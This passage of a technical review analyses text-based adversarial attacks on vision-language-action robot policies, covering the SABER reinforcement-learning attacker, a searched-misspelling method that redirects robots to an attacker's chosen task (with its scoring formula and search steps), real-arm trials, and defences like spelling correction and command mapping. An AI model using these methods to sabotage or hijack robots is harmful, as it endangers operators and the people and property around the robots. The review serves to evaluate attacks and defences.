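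A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes choices that led to positive scores more likely and choices that led to negative scores less likely. Suppose the attacker makes four attempts, each with a penalty of 0.1, and only one makes the robot fail. The rewards are 0.9, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, with a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The successful attempt scores about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. The method needs only the outcomes of the robot policy's rollouts, not the policy's gradients.

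### Results on six policies

The researchers trained the attacker against π0.5 on seven tasks from each LIBERO suite, with eight episodes per task. They then tested it on the other three tasks in each suite, with five rollouts per task. Each policy therefore had 15 rollouts per suite, and one rollout is worth 6.7 percentage points. The suite columns give the net number of rollouts lost to the attack, calculated from the success rates in *SABER*:

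| Policy | Success with no attack | Success under attack | Spatial (of 15) | Object (of 15) | Goal (of 15) | Long (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 91.7% | 65.0% | 2 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| π0.5 | 96.7% | 80.0% | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 98.3% | 83.3% | 1 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| X-VLA | 86.7% | 66.7% | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| InternVLA-M1 | 95.0% | 75.0% | 1 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| DeepThinkVLA | 95.0% | 70.0% | 1 | 1 | 10 | 3 |

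On average, the attack reduced task success by 48.9 percentage points on Goal, about 15.5 on Long, and 8.9 on both Spatial and Object. These figures exclude ordinary failures. The Goal results cover only three tasks, so failing all five runs of one task lowers a policy's success rate by 33.3 points, the same drop X-VLA showed.

The attack did no more damage to π0.5, the policy the attacker was trained on, than to the other five policies. π0.5 lost 10 of its 60 rollouts, and the others lost 12.8 on average. The attacker has probably learned to exploit weaknesses that many policies share. InternVLA-M1 and DeepThinkVLA, which produce intermediate reasoning, lost 12 and 15 rollouts, so there is no sign that reasoning protected them.

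As in VLA-Fool, text attacks did the most damage on Goal, where the robot depends on the instruction to identify the task. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured this dependence by giving policies the instruction for another task in the same suite. π0.5 lost all of its success on Goal, 67% on Object, 39% on Long and 27% on Spatial. This fits SABER's results on Goal and Spatial, but not on Object. SABER had no net effect there even though π0.5 depends heavily on the instruction, so a policy can need its instruction and still tolerate changes to it.

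### Extra steps and constraint violations

The second attacker lengthened the average rollout from 183.7 to 282.3 steps. The increase averaged 55% across the policies. On Goal, the average rose from 104.1 to 263.0 steps.

Some or all of this increase could be ordinary failure, since a robot that never finishes keeps moving until time runs out. If the limit was 520 steps, failing 38% of Goal rollouts would explain the whole increase there, even if the successful ones took no longer than usual. *SABER* doesn't report how often the robots failed under this attacker. On Spatial, GR00T-N1.5 went from 133.7 steps to 514.7, which suggests that it ran out of time in nearly every rollout.

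The third attacker raised the average number of constraint violations per rollout across the policies by 33%, from 617.8 to 822.6. These violations include collisions, excessive force, movements beyond a joint's limits and abnormally large actions. The count rose from 271.5 to 703.7 on Goal but barely changed on Spatial and Object, although InternVLA-M1's violations on Spatial fell from 475.9 to 130.3.

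It is hard to judge danger from these numbers. The policies commit more than three "violations" per step even without an attack, so the count must include a lot of routine contact. A robot that fails and keeps moving also has more time to accumulate violations.

### An untrained model with the same tools

The researchers compared SABER with GPT-5 mini, using the same tools but no training. They also trained a version of SABER without the supervised examples:

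| Attacker | Tool calls | Character edits | Success lost | Steps, relative to normal | Violations, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.93 | 168.8 | 14.5 points | 1.37× | 1.25× |
| SABER | 3.10 | 76.5 | 16.7 points | 1.38× | 1.27× |
| SABER without examples | 2.76 | 11.8 | 8.7 points | not reported | not reported |

SABER's scores match its results on π0.5, so the comparison probably covers only that policy. If so, its 16.7 points equal 10 of 60 rollouts, and its 2.2-point lead over GPT-5 mini is little more than one rollout. With 60 independent rollouts per attacker and success rates near 80%, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. GPT-5 mini's 14.5 isn't a possible result from 60 rollouts (nine would give 15.0), so the number of tests may have differed too. The other two scores are almost identical.

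The experiment therefore doesn't establish that training made the attack more effective. SABER also learned from GPT-5 mini's examples before it received any rewards, so the small model may only have matched its teacher. Testing the model after the supervised stage alone would show what reinforcement learning added, but the researchers don't report such a test.

The saving in edits is much larger, with SABER making 55% fewer character edits and 21% fewer tool calls than GPT-5 mini. That is a useful result for a three-billion-parameter model, which an attacker can run without paying for a larger one. However, SABER's training penalised visible edits, and GPT-5 mini had no such training. Asking GPT-5 mini to make as few changes as possible would be an easy way to find out how much of the saving requires reinforcement learning.

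### Learning without examples

Without supervised examples, the attacker reduced success by only 8.7 points. GRPO's scoring may explain why. If none of the attempts in a group makes the robot fail, they differ only in their visibility penalties, and the attempt with the smallest edit receives the best score. The attacker then learns to make small edits before it has found any that work. Supervised examples help because the attacker starts with edits that sometimes succeed, which the reward can then reinforce.

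The researchers offer a similar explanation and point to the drop from 76.5 character edits to 11.8. But elsewhere they report an average of 13.0 edits for the fully trained failure attacker. The figure of 76.5 may be an average over all three attackers, two of which make far more edits. If so, the failure attackers trained with and without examples make edits of about the same size, and the examples mainly helped the model choose better ones.

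The loss of effectiveness is also uncertain, because the difference between 16.7 and 8.7 points is about 1.2 standard errors if each version had 60 rollouts. The paper's text gives the difference as 5.8 points, but that is the gap between the version without examples and GPT-5 mini. The result is reasonable evidence that GRPO alone didn't find a strong attack in this experiment, but weak evidence about how much the examples contributed.

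Tong, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming* that attackers trained by ordinary reinforcement learning tend to repeat a few tricks. Their method rewards variety as well as task failure, and it reduced average task success from 93.33% to 5.85% in tests on π0 and OpenVLA. Trained attackers can therefore reduce success far more than SABER did, though the two methods may allow very different changes to the instruction.

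If SABER's training converged on a few tricks, an attacker could write them down as templates and wouldn't need the trained model. Its developers found that token edits came to dominate during training, but don't report how varied those edits were.

### What a fixed template might have achieved

These tests compared SABER only with another language model that chose edits for each instruction. They didn't include a standard typo, a random word swap or any of the fixed text injections from VLA-Fool. Other studies give some idea of how such baselines might have performed.

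For π0.5, plain rewording is a weak attack. Li and colleagues found that one paraphrase cost it 7.2 points on Goal and had no clear effect on the other suites. Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, measured a similar loss and compared it with two searches on the same suite:

| Wording of the instruction | π0.5's success on Goal |
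|---|---|
| Original | 96.8% |
| Rephrased, no search | 90.7% |
| Embodied Red Teaming | 62.3% |
| Q-DIG | 67.5% |

Q-DIG asks a model for instructions in eight styles, such as slang or needlessly formal language. For each style, it keeps the instruction with the highest value of p(1 − p), where p is the robot's success rate. This value peaks when the robot succeeds half the time, so the search avoids instructions that nobody could follow. The original wording was tested in 500 rollouts and each of the other three in 1,000. Q-DIG's search lowered the success rate by 23 to 28 percentage points more than rephrasing did. The claim that feedback from the robot makes a text attack stronger has much better support from this result than from SABER's own baseline.

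X-VLA's success rate, by contrast, fell from 97.8% to 62.1% on LIBERO-Para, a benchmark of paraphrased Goal instructions, according to results collected in *CoBoVLA* (2026). That loss of 35.7 points, with no search against the policy, is slightly larger than the 33.3 points lost under SABER. The benchmark's paraphrases often rename objects, whereas Li and colleagues kept every object's name, which may be why their paraphrases did less harm.

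Even neutral text can lower a policy's performance. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) added ordinary English words that named no object, direction or action. Two such words lowered SmolVLA's score on Goal by 61.6 points. On Object, 32 of them lowered π0.5's score by 16.4 points, although SABER had no net effect on π0.5 in that suite. The added words barely affected most of the other policies they tested on Object.

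A more basic problem with SABER's failure rate is that its tools can replace the name of an object, and the developers report no check that the edited instruction still asks for the original task. "Put the bowl on the plate" and "put the bowl on the stove" are both tasks in the Goal suite and differ by four character edits. SABER averages 10.3 edits on that suite.

If an edit turns one task into another, the attack counts as a success even when the robot follows the edited instruction correctly. When Ide and colleagues gave policies the instruction for a different Goal task, the robots carried out the new task in 76% to 99% of rollouts and the original in none. Some of the 44 Goal rollouts lost under SABER could therefore be cases where the robot correctly followed the edited instruction. A random swap of object names would be the right baseline, and it might cause more failures than SABER.

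### Does a small edit go unnoticed?

The number of character edits is easy to compute and penalise, but it is a crude measure of stealth. A person reading the instruction might notice a misspelling but miss a correctly spelled word that changes the task. Penalising the count also favours short edits over natural rewordings, which can change most of the characters without looking suspicious.

The 200-edit limit is generous for instructions as short as "Put the bowl on the plate", which has 25 characters. The attacker that adds extra steps makes an average of 130 edits on Goal. Because an edit distance can't exceed the length of the longer text, its finished instructions must average roughly 130 characters or more, about five times the length of that example. Only the failure attacker, with 13.0 edits on average, makes what most people would call small changes. *Trajectory-Level Redirection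 Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a search for misspellings that needed only about five on a policy called VLA-0.

Srikanth and colleagues instead had 40 participants rank instructions from three methods by how human they sounded, with 1 as the most human. Q-DIG's instructions had an average rank of 1.67, compared with 2.10 for plain rephrasing and 2.24 for Embodied Red Teaming. Q-DIG's search therefore produced instructions that participants ranked as more human-sounding than plain rephrasings, even though they also made the robot fail more often. SABER's developers ran no comparable test, so their edit counts measure how much of the text changed, but not whether anyone would notice.

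## A plain command against a searched misspelling

An attacker who wants a robot to put a bowl on the plate instead of the stove can write "put the bowl on the plate". *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, a study from June 2026, found that plain commands like this worked in 69.4% to 94.8% of cases, depending on the policy. They don't count as attacks in the study because a person reading the instruction would notice. The attacker must instead find a misspelling that still reads as the original command but makes the robot put the bowl on the plate. The search for misspellings covered only cases in which the plain command had already worked, and it succeeded in 82.8% to 97.5% of them. These higher rates therefore don't show that the misspelling is the stronger attack.

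### The simplest template

The plain command is the simplest kind of template. The attacker replaces the user's instruction with another and only needs to know which objects are on the table. The policy receives one clear order, whereas VLA-Fool's context override leaves the original instruction in place.

The study tested nine policies on all four LIBERO suites. Before searching for a misspelling, the researchers ran the robot once with the original command and once with the plain command for the attacker's task. They searched only if both runs succeeded. The ASR here is the share of searches that ended with the robot completing the attacker's task and failing the original one.

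| Policy | Plain command, all cases | Misspelling, cases searched | Misspelling, all cases (at most) | Character edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 69.4% | 91.8% | 64% | 3.7 |
| Octo | 70.8% | 88.6% | 63% | 4.2 |
| MolmoAct | 82.1% | 93.4% | 77% | 3.1 |
| π0-FAST | 82.9% | 95.6% | 80% | 2.4 |
| SmolVLA | 85.4% | 94.7% | 81% | 3.3 |
| π0.5 | 91.7% | 97.5% | 89% | 2.6 |
| VLA-0 | 91.9% | 82.8% | 76% | 5.4 |
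| GR00T-N1 | 92.6% | 96.8% | 90% | 2.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.8% | 93.9% | 89% | 3.8 |

The fourth column multiplies the plain command's success rate in each suite by the misspelling's, then averages the four results. This average is an upper limit because the search also skipped cases where the original command failed. A misspelling might have worked in some of those cases, but they weren't tested. On the cases searched, the plain command's score is 100% by definition, so no misspelling could have beaten it.

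### What the attacker may write

An instruction has to satisfy four rules:

1. It differs from the original by at most 12 single-character edits.
2. It is readable, with at least two words, no invisible characters and not too much punctuation. Letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones are acceptable.
3. It contains no word for the target, no synonym or misspelling of one, and no phrase that corrects or cancels an order. The researchers fix the list of banned words before the search starts.
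4. It still asks for the original task, according to three automatic tests. The first corrects the spelling and compares the action, object, relation and destination with the original. The second looks for the closest entry in a list of known commands. The third asks a language model.

The third and fourth rules exclude both the plain command and the context override, and would also exclude any SABER edit that names a different object. The edit limit alone would not exclude the plain command, which in this example is four edits from the original.

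The search involves no human reader. The researchers compared the language model's judgements with human labels when setting it up, but they report no test of whether people would accept the finished instructions. A reader would probably take the misspelling for a typing error, and that may be enough for the attacker's purposes.

### How the search finds a misspelling

The search compares the policy's actions under three instructions: the original, the plain command for the attacker's task, and a candidate misspelling. It works as follows:

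1. Save the images from the two successful runs, and record the action the policy takes on each image under the original and the plain command.
2. Generate up to 512 candidates by adding, deleting, replacing or swapping letters, changing spaces or punctuation, or adding a harmless word at the end. Discard any that break the rules.
3. Run the policy on the saved images under each remaining candidate, and score how closely its actions match those under the plain command.
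4. Try up to 16 promising candidates in complete rollouts.
5. If none succeeds, add the images from up to four of these rollouts to the collection and start again from step 2, for up to eight rounds.
6. Once a candidate succeeds, undo its edits one at a time and keep only those the attack needs.

For the score in step 3, let a be the action under the candidate, a_o the action under the original command and a_t the action under the plain command. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the program computes

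d_t = ‖a − a_t‖² / ‖a_o − a_t‖²

d_o = ‖a − a_o‖² / ‖a_o − a_t‖²

score = max(0, d_t − d_o + 0.05) + 0.5 · d_t + 0.02 · (number of edits)

The score averages the first two terms over the images, giving more weight to early images and to those where the two commands produce different movements. Lower scores are better. Suppose the original command would leave the hand where it is and the plain command would move it 10 mm to the right. A one-letter edit that moves it 7 mm to the right has d_t = 0.09 and d_o = 0.49, and scores 0.065. An edit that moves it 10 mm to the left scores 5.07, although it disrupts the original movement more. Misspellings that reproduce the effect of the attacker's command therefore score better than those that only disrupt the original movement.

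The attacker needs the policy's outputs and a way to restart the same scene many times. The program can use gradients to suggest edits but doesn't need them.

### Why the search reuses the states it visits

A misspelling that imitates the plain command on saved images may stop doing so once the robot has moved somewhere those images don't show. The study gives a bound on how far the robot can drift. Let δ_K be the distance, after K decisions, between the state the robot reaches under the misspelling and the one it would have reached under the plain command. Then

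δ_K ≤ L_u · Σ_k α^(K−1−k) · ε_k

where k runs from 0 to K − 1. Here ε_k is the difference between the actions the two instructions produce at the state the misspelling has actually led to, L_u limits how far a change in action can shift the state, and α is the factor by which an existing gap can grow at each step.

Suppose L_u is 1, α is 1.5 and there are five decisions. An error of 1 mm in the first decision can grow to 1.5⁴, or about 5.1 mm, by the end, while the same error in the last decision adds only 1 mm. With an error of 1 mm in every decision, the total is at most 13.2 mm. If α were 0.8, the first error would shrink to 0.4 mm and the total would be at most 3.4 mm.

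If the bound is smaller than the margin by which the plain command succeeds, the misspelling must succeed too. Because ε_k refers to states the misspelling produces, collecting images from those states makes sense. However, the bound doesn't show that a suitable misspelling exists, and it assumes that small changes have small effects, which is often false when a gripper touches an object.

### How much the search adds

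The researchers tested weaker versions of the search on π0.5 in the Goal suite, under the same rules:

| Method | ASR | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Random edits | 11.7% | 1,846 |
| Scoring on fixed images | 54.8% | 239 |
| No comparison with the original command | 71.6% | 164 |
| No reuse of visited states | 79.3% | 104 |
| Full method | 95.1% | 41.6 |

The full method beat random edits by 83 points. This is among the best evidence in this literature that optimisation strengthens a text attack, since both attackers had the same goal and limits. Comparing candidates with the original command as well as the target added 23.5 points, more than the 15.8 from reusing visited states. A follow-up, *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026), also reuses attacked states, but it changes the camera image.

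Random edits do much better when any failure by the robot counts as a successful attack. Li and colleagues gave OpenVLA instructions with ready-made typing errors and odd capitals, a few of which also changed the wording. Without any search, these edits lowered its success rate on the Spatial suite by 28.8 points. Correctly spelled changes can also cause failures. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that π0.5 turned on a LIBERO stove every time when told to "switch on the stove", but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". A template can easily make a robot fail, but it rarely makes the robot do a specific different task unless it names that task.

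Some of the 11.7% may be due to chance. According to *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026), earlier studies found that policies trained on LIBERO carry out a default task when the instruction is empty or meaningless. If the attacker's target is one of the nine other Goal tasks, the task a policy defaults to after a garbled instruction would match it about 11% of the time.

The query counts are much less convincing than the success rates. π0.5 carries out five actions per query, and its normal Goal rollouts last about 105 steps in *SABER*, or 21 queries. The redirection study's totals are meant to include the run with the original command, the run with the plain command and a final check. Those three rollouts would take about 63 queries before any candidate was scored, so the reported 41.6 can't be the full total. The figures may still rank the methods correctly if the same mistake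 affects them all. They also leave out the queries used in failed searches, which understates the count most for random edits.

### The corrupted destination word

To see how a misspelling works, the researchers traced its effect through π0.5. They held the camera image fixed, ran the policy with the misspelled instruction, and replaced the internal values for one piece of text at one layer with those from the original command. Restoring the values for the misspelled destination removed the movement towards the attacker's target, while restoring those for ordinary words such as "put" or "bowl" had little effect.

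This shows which word the attack depends on, but not why a damaged "stove" acts like "plate". In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) suggest that π0.5 treats an instruction partly as a key for looking up a learned movement, which may explain the effect. In 120 Goal rollouts with altered instructions or scenes, π0.5 carried out a different familiar task 44 times. For 45 rollouts of this kind, they compared the policy's internal state with the states produced by the ten training commands. In 34 of them, the closest match was the command for the task the robot carried out. A misspelling may therefore work by moving the internal state closer to another command's.

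Chen and colleagues also replaced the internal state throughout a rollout with one from another task. The arm finished nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 rollouts, against none of 200 without the replacement. But it never completed the other task, so changing the state can redirect a movement without the full, successful redirection that the June study reports.

### One scene, searched and tested

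In simulation, the researchers check a misspelling in the scene where they found it, with every object in the same starting position. They also fix the random seed for policies that use random numbers. The ASR therefore measures how often the search can find a misspelling that works once, in one known scene. It doesn't measure how often the same misspelling would work if the bowl started two centimetres to the left.

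The search can try up to 128 candidates in that scene, so some of its successes may be luck. The low score for random edits shows that luck alone isn't enough, but even with an ASR near 100%, the misspellings may seldom work in other scenes. Testing each one in 20 new scenes would show how often they do.

Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. The ASR for π0.5 on Goal is 95.1% in the comparison of search methods but 97.9% in the results for each suite. The difference is small enough to come from separate runs, although the tables omit the case counts needed to judge this. The study describes its edit counts as medians, but the median of whole numbers can't be 2.6 or 3.7. These values match the averages of the suite means, so the overall figure of about 3.4 edits is a mean.

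### Do policies follow the plain command this often?

The plain command's success rates are harder to accept. Chen and colleagues also changed the task in the instruction and ran the official π0.5 on it, in 500 rollouts per suite:

| Suite | Redirection study, plain command | Chen and colleagues, changed task |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 94.2% | 53.0% |
| Object | 96.8% | 11.0% |
| Goal | 92.5% | 21.2% |
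| Long | 83.3% | 17.0% |

A simple program that knew the objects' positions completed 90 of 100 attempts on Object, so impossible tasks don't explain the low score there. On Spatial, Chen and colleagues also ran 30 rollouts with a changed destination, and the robot took the bowl to the original destination every time.

OpenVLA-OFT raises the same problem. When Li and colleagues told it to fetch a different grocery item on the Object suite, it still fetched the original item 96% of the time. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) likewise concludes that this policy ignores the instruction when the scene's layout identifies the task. Yet the redirection study reports that a plain command for a different task worked in 97.2% of Object cases, and that a misspelling worked in 95.0% of the Object cases where it searched for one. A policy that ignores the correctly spelled name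 of another object shouldn't be so easy to redirect with a misspelling of the original.

The choice of targets could explain some of this. The study required only that the target be possible in the scene, but the researchers may have favoured tasks the policies already knew. On Goal, that would explain the gap, because the policies that Ide and colleagues tested usually carried out commands taken from other Goal tasks. The other suites mostly have one training task per layout, so they offer few familiar alternatives. The Goal results are therefore the most believable, and the comparisons of search methods and defences come from that suite.

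### Why SABER's rates are so much lower

SABER lowered π0.5's success rate by 16.7 points overall and 46.7 points on Goal, using about 13 character edits. The redirection study reports 97.5% attack success with 2.6 edits, and its objective is harder because the robot has to complete the attacker's task.

The main difference is when the attacker can experiment. SABER learns from rollouts during training, then edits instructions for unfamiliar tasks without feedback from the robot. The redirection search tests its candidates on the same scene used to evaluate it. If one SABER edit has a 46.7% chance of making a Goal task fail, an attacker who could test five independent edits would have about a 96% chance of finding one that works. Edits to the same short instruction wouldn't be fully independent, but even a few trials would help a great deal.

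The two studies also count different cases. The redirection study drops cases where the plain command fails, which are likely to be those where the text has little influence on the policy. SABER's average includes such cases, and SABER had almost no effect on Spatial and Object. Its lower rates apply to an attacker who has one attempt at a new task, while the redirection rates apply to one who can rehearse.

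### Trials on a real arm

The researchers repeated the attack on an SO-100, a small tabletop arm, with π0.5, SmolVLA and GR00T-N1. They trained each policy on 50 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, and ran the search for misspellings on the arm itself. All three policies reliably completed the original tasks under the normal commands, but their success on those tasks collapsed under the misspelled ones.

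These trials are a better test than the simulation in one respect, because the researchers moved the objects by up to about 3 cm and turned them by up to about 15 degrees between the 15 trials of each command. A misspelling that worked in only one exact arrangement would have failed most of the trials. Whoever judged the final positions didn't see the history of the search.

However, the policies were easy to attack because they were trained on only one wording of each task. The trials compared the searched misspelling with the original and plain commands, but not with a random misspelling, so they don't show how much of the collapse in the arm's performance required a search.

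### Cleaning the instruction

A program that tidies the text before the policy reads it is an obvious defence. The researchers tested five, again with π0.5 on Goal:

| Cleaning step | ASR | Normal success retained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 100% |
| Standardise unusual characters | 92.4% | 99.7% |
| Remove extra spaces | 83.7% | 99.4% |
| Remove punctuation | 58.3% | 98.6% |
| Correct the spelling | 31.8% | 96.9% |
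| Replace with the closest known command | 7.4% | 94.2% |

The attacker in these tests knows about the defence. The researchers reran the whole search with the cleaning step in place, so every candidate passed through it before reaching the policy. This is a much stricter test than cleaning misspellings made for an undefended robot.

The step that standardises characters also removes extra spaces, so it should be at least as effective as removing spaces alone, but its ASR is 8.7 points higher. Unless the program differs from its description, the search's results vary by several points from run to run, and small differences in the table mean little. That variation is far too small to explain the drop from 95.1% to 7.4%.

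The study's fourth rule allows an instruction only if, after spelling correction, the closest known command is the original one. A defender who corrected the spelling and then chose the closest command in the same way would therefore recover the original command from every misspelling the rules allow. The defence in the table is weaker because it skips the spelling correction, which leaves the attacker a small chance of success.

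Mapping instructions to known commands does more harm than the table shows. The loss of 5.8% probably comes from variation between runs or a differently worded list, since a correctly written Goal command is its own closest match. The main harm comes when a user wants something that isn't on the list. If asked to move a mug next to a plate, the robot may put it on the plate, because that is the closest command on the list. Li and colleagues found that matching to the closest training command failed for a quarter of the Spatial instructions they had restructured.

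*Harness Compilation* (2026) tested a similar mapping on X-VLA under a mixture of disturbances. The policy completed 65.0% of valid tasks with the mapping and 63.9% without it, so the mapping did no harm. But the test also included 40 instructions that didn't match the scene, and the robot refused none of them in either condition.

Spelling correction is less restrictive, but it depends on its vocabulary. If the vocabulary contains "pen" but not "pan", the correction may send the robot to the wrong object. *ReasonBreak* (2026) uses a similar method for driving policies, correcting words against a small fixed vocabulary, and reports large reductions in attack success. It uses simple rules because a language model would respond too slowly for driving.

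Watts and Cui rewrite instructions into wording that suits the policy instead of mapping them back to a fixed list. They measure how well π0 handles many wordings of a few tasks, then have a language model turn the results into ten to twenty rules for rephrasing. Applying the rules once to each new instruction raised π0's success on twelve other tasks by a relative 16% to 27%. A defence that also improves ordinary use is easier to justify, but these tests used fixed sets of wordings, not an attacker searching for wordings that defeat the rules.

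Li and colleagues found that querying OpenVLA with four wordings of a command and choosing the most typical action lowered its success on Spatial from 85.6% to 68.8%, even though one of the four was the original command. The policy had learned one wording per task, so the other three mostly added errors.

Training on varied wordings worked much better. After about an hour of extra training with 210 wordings of the ten Spatial commands, a paraphrase no longer lowered OpenVLA's success. The same amount of training on the original wordings left a loss of 32 points. Training on varied wordings also cut the loss from typing errors from 28.8 points to 6.8, although it included no typing errors. The policy still depended on its instruction, completing only 2.8% of tasks when given the wrong one. Nobody has run the redirection search against a policy trained this way.

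None of these defences stops the plain command. "Put the bowl on the plate" is correctly spelled and on the list of known commands, so every cleaning step passes it to the policy unchanged. To stop it, the operator has to control who can send instructions, or have someone check them against what the robot is meant to be doing.
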